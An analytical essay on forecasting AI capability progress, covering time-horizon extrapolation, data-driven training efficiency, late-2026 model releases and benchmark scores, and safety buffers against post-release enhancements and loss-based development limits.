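A forecast from the spring, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, shows how extrapolating from a single jump can mislead. It put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 87 hours and considered what would happen if the horizon doubled every month, the pace that model implied. By the end of 2026, models would complete tasks that take a person more than five years. The author considered this unlikely and thought the jump was probably an outlier, but still put roughly even odds on AI being able to automate all AI research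 before 2028. Naam's data make the five-year scenario look far off for ordinary work, although they don't directly test the forecast for 2028.

Marcus doubts that larger models caused much of the recent progress. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he credits code interpreters, verification and scaffolds for a lot of it. The experiments on scaffolds partly support him, but OpenAI's loss figures are evidence against his view because they come from base models working without any tools.

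Data and training environments could also become bottlenecks, as Epoch AI warned when it forecast larger runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and tested only fairly easy questions. If frontier models are similar, future progress depends heavily on finding or making better data, which isn't necessarily scarce but doesn't come automatically with a bigger cluster.

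It is hard to judge how much a lower loss will improve models because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Mint summarises Pachocki's view that reductions in loss will shrink as models approach this minimum, but that each small reduction will bring a larger leap in intelligence. This may be true, but it is difficult to test, since a slower fall in loss would fit both a coming leap and ordinary diminishing returns.

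Cost also pushes developers towards smaller steps. The November releases largely offered similar or better results for less money. GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, was also 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In Anthropic's own tests, it scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, compared with 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 from September, which is a solid gain but hardly a leap. Progress was much faster on OpenAI's new test of medicinal chemistry, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5%, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol from July. However, that test has only 99 questions, and OpenAI wrote it.

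The forecast therefore differs for each kind of leap. Models will very probably start to succeed regularly at more of the long tasks they now rarely complete, since this requires only that they keep getting more reliable. A public release far above the trend is less likely while companies release flagships every few months, unless one of them has held back a much better model, as OpenAI's internal results suggest it may have. New kinds of ability are plausible if loss keeps falling, but there is no good basis for predicting which ones or when.

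### Improvement after release

A model can also become much more capable after its developer has tested and released it. According to Epoch AI's survey with Davidson and colleagues, an enhancement can make a model dangerous by improving it at nearly everything, including harmful tasks, or by adding one risky ability, such as control of laboratory equipment.

For this reason, Epoch AI suggests a safety buffer, which means applying protective measures at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. Suppose a developer decides that a model trained with 100 units of compute would be dangerous without protection. If it expects later enhancements to be equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, it should start protecting models at 20 units, or at 5 units if it expects a twentyfold increase.

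That factor is hard to choose. A write-up for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, tried to estimate how fast it grows by looking for a trend over time in the compute-equivalent gains from the Davidson survey. An assessor could then predict how much a given base model would improve in the years after release. This approach treats gains on very different benchmarks as gains on one average task. It also requires an assumption about how enhancements combine. Two methods that each give a factor of 5 might together give 25, or barely more than 5 if they correct the same errors. In the example above, the first case would lower the starting point from 20 units to 4, and the second would leave it near 20.

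SaferAI's researchers said their estimates were very rough and involved a lot of guesswork. They concluded that existing data were insufficient and wanted experiments that combine enhancements and measure dangerous abilities directly. Their caution seems right, because the same change can help on one benchmark and hurt on another. There is still a case for some buffer, especially for models whose weights are public or stolen, because nobody can recall those copies. A developer that keeps control of the weights can test again and restrict access.

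Pachocki's proposal faces the same problem. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. Because further training can improve a model without changing its loss, a limit on loss alone would need its own buffer. Kaplan notes that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, though o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. He prefers to combine several safeguards, including capability tests after training, external auditors working inside the companies, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model to help build the next one.
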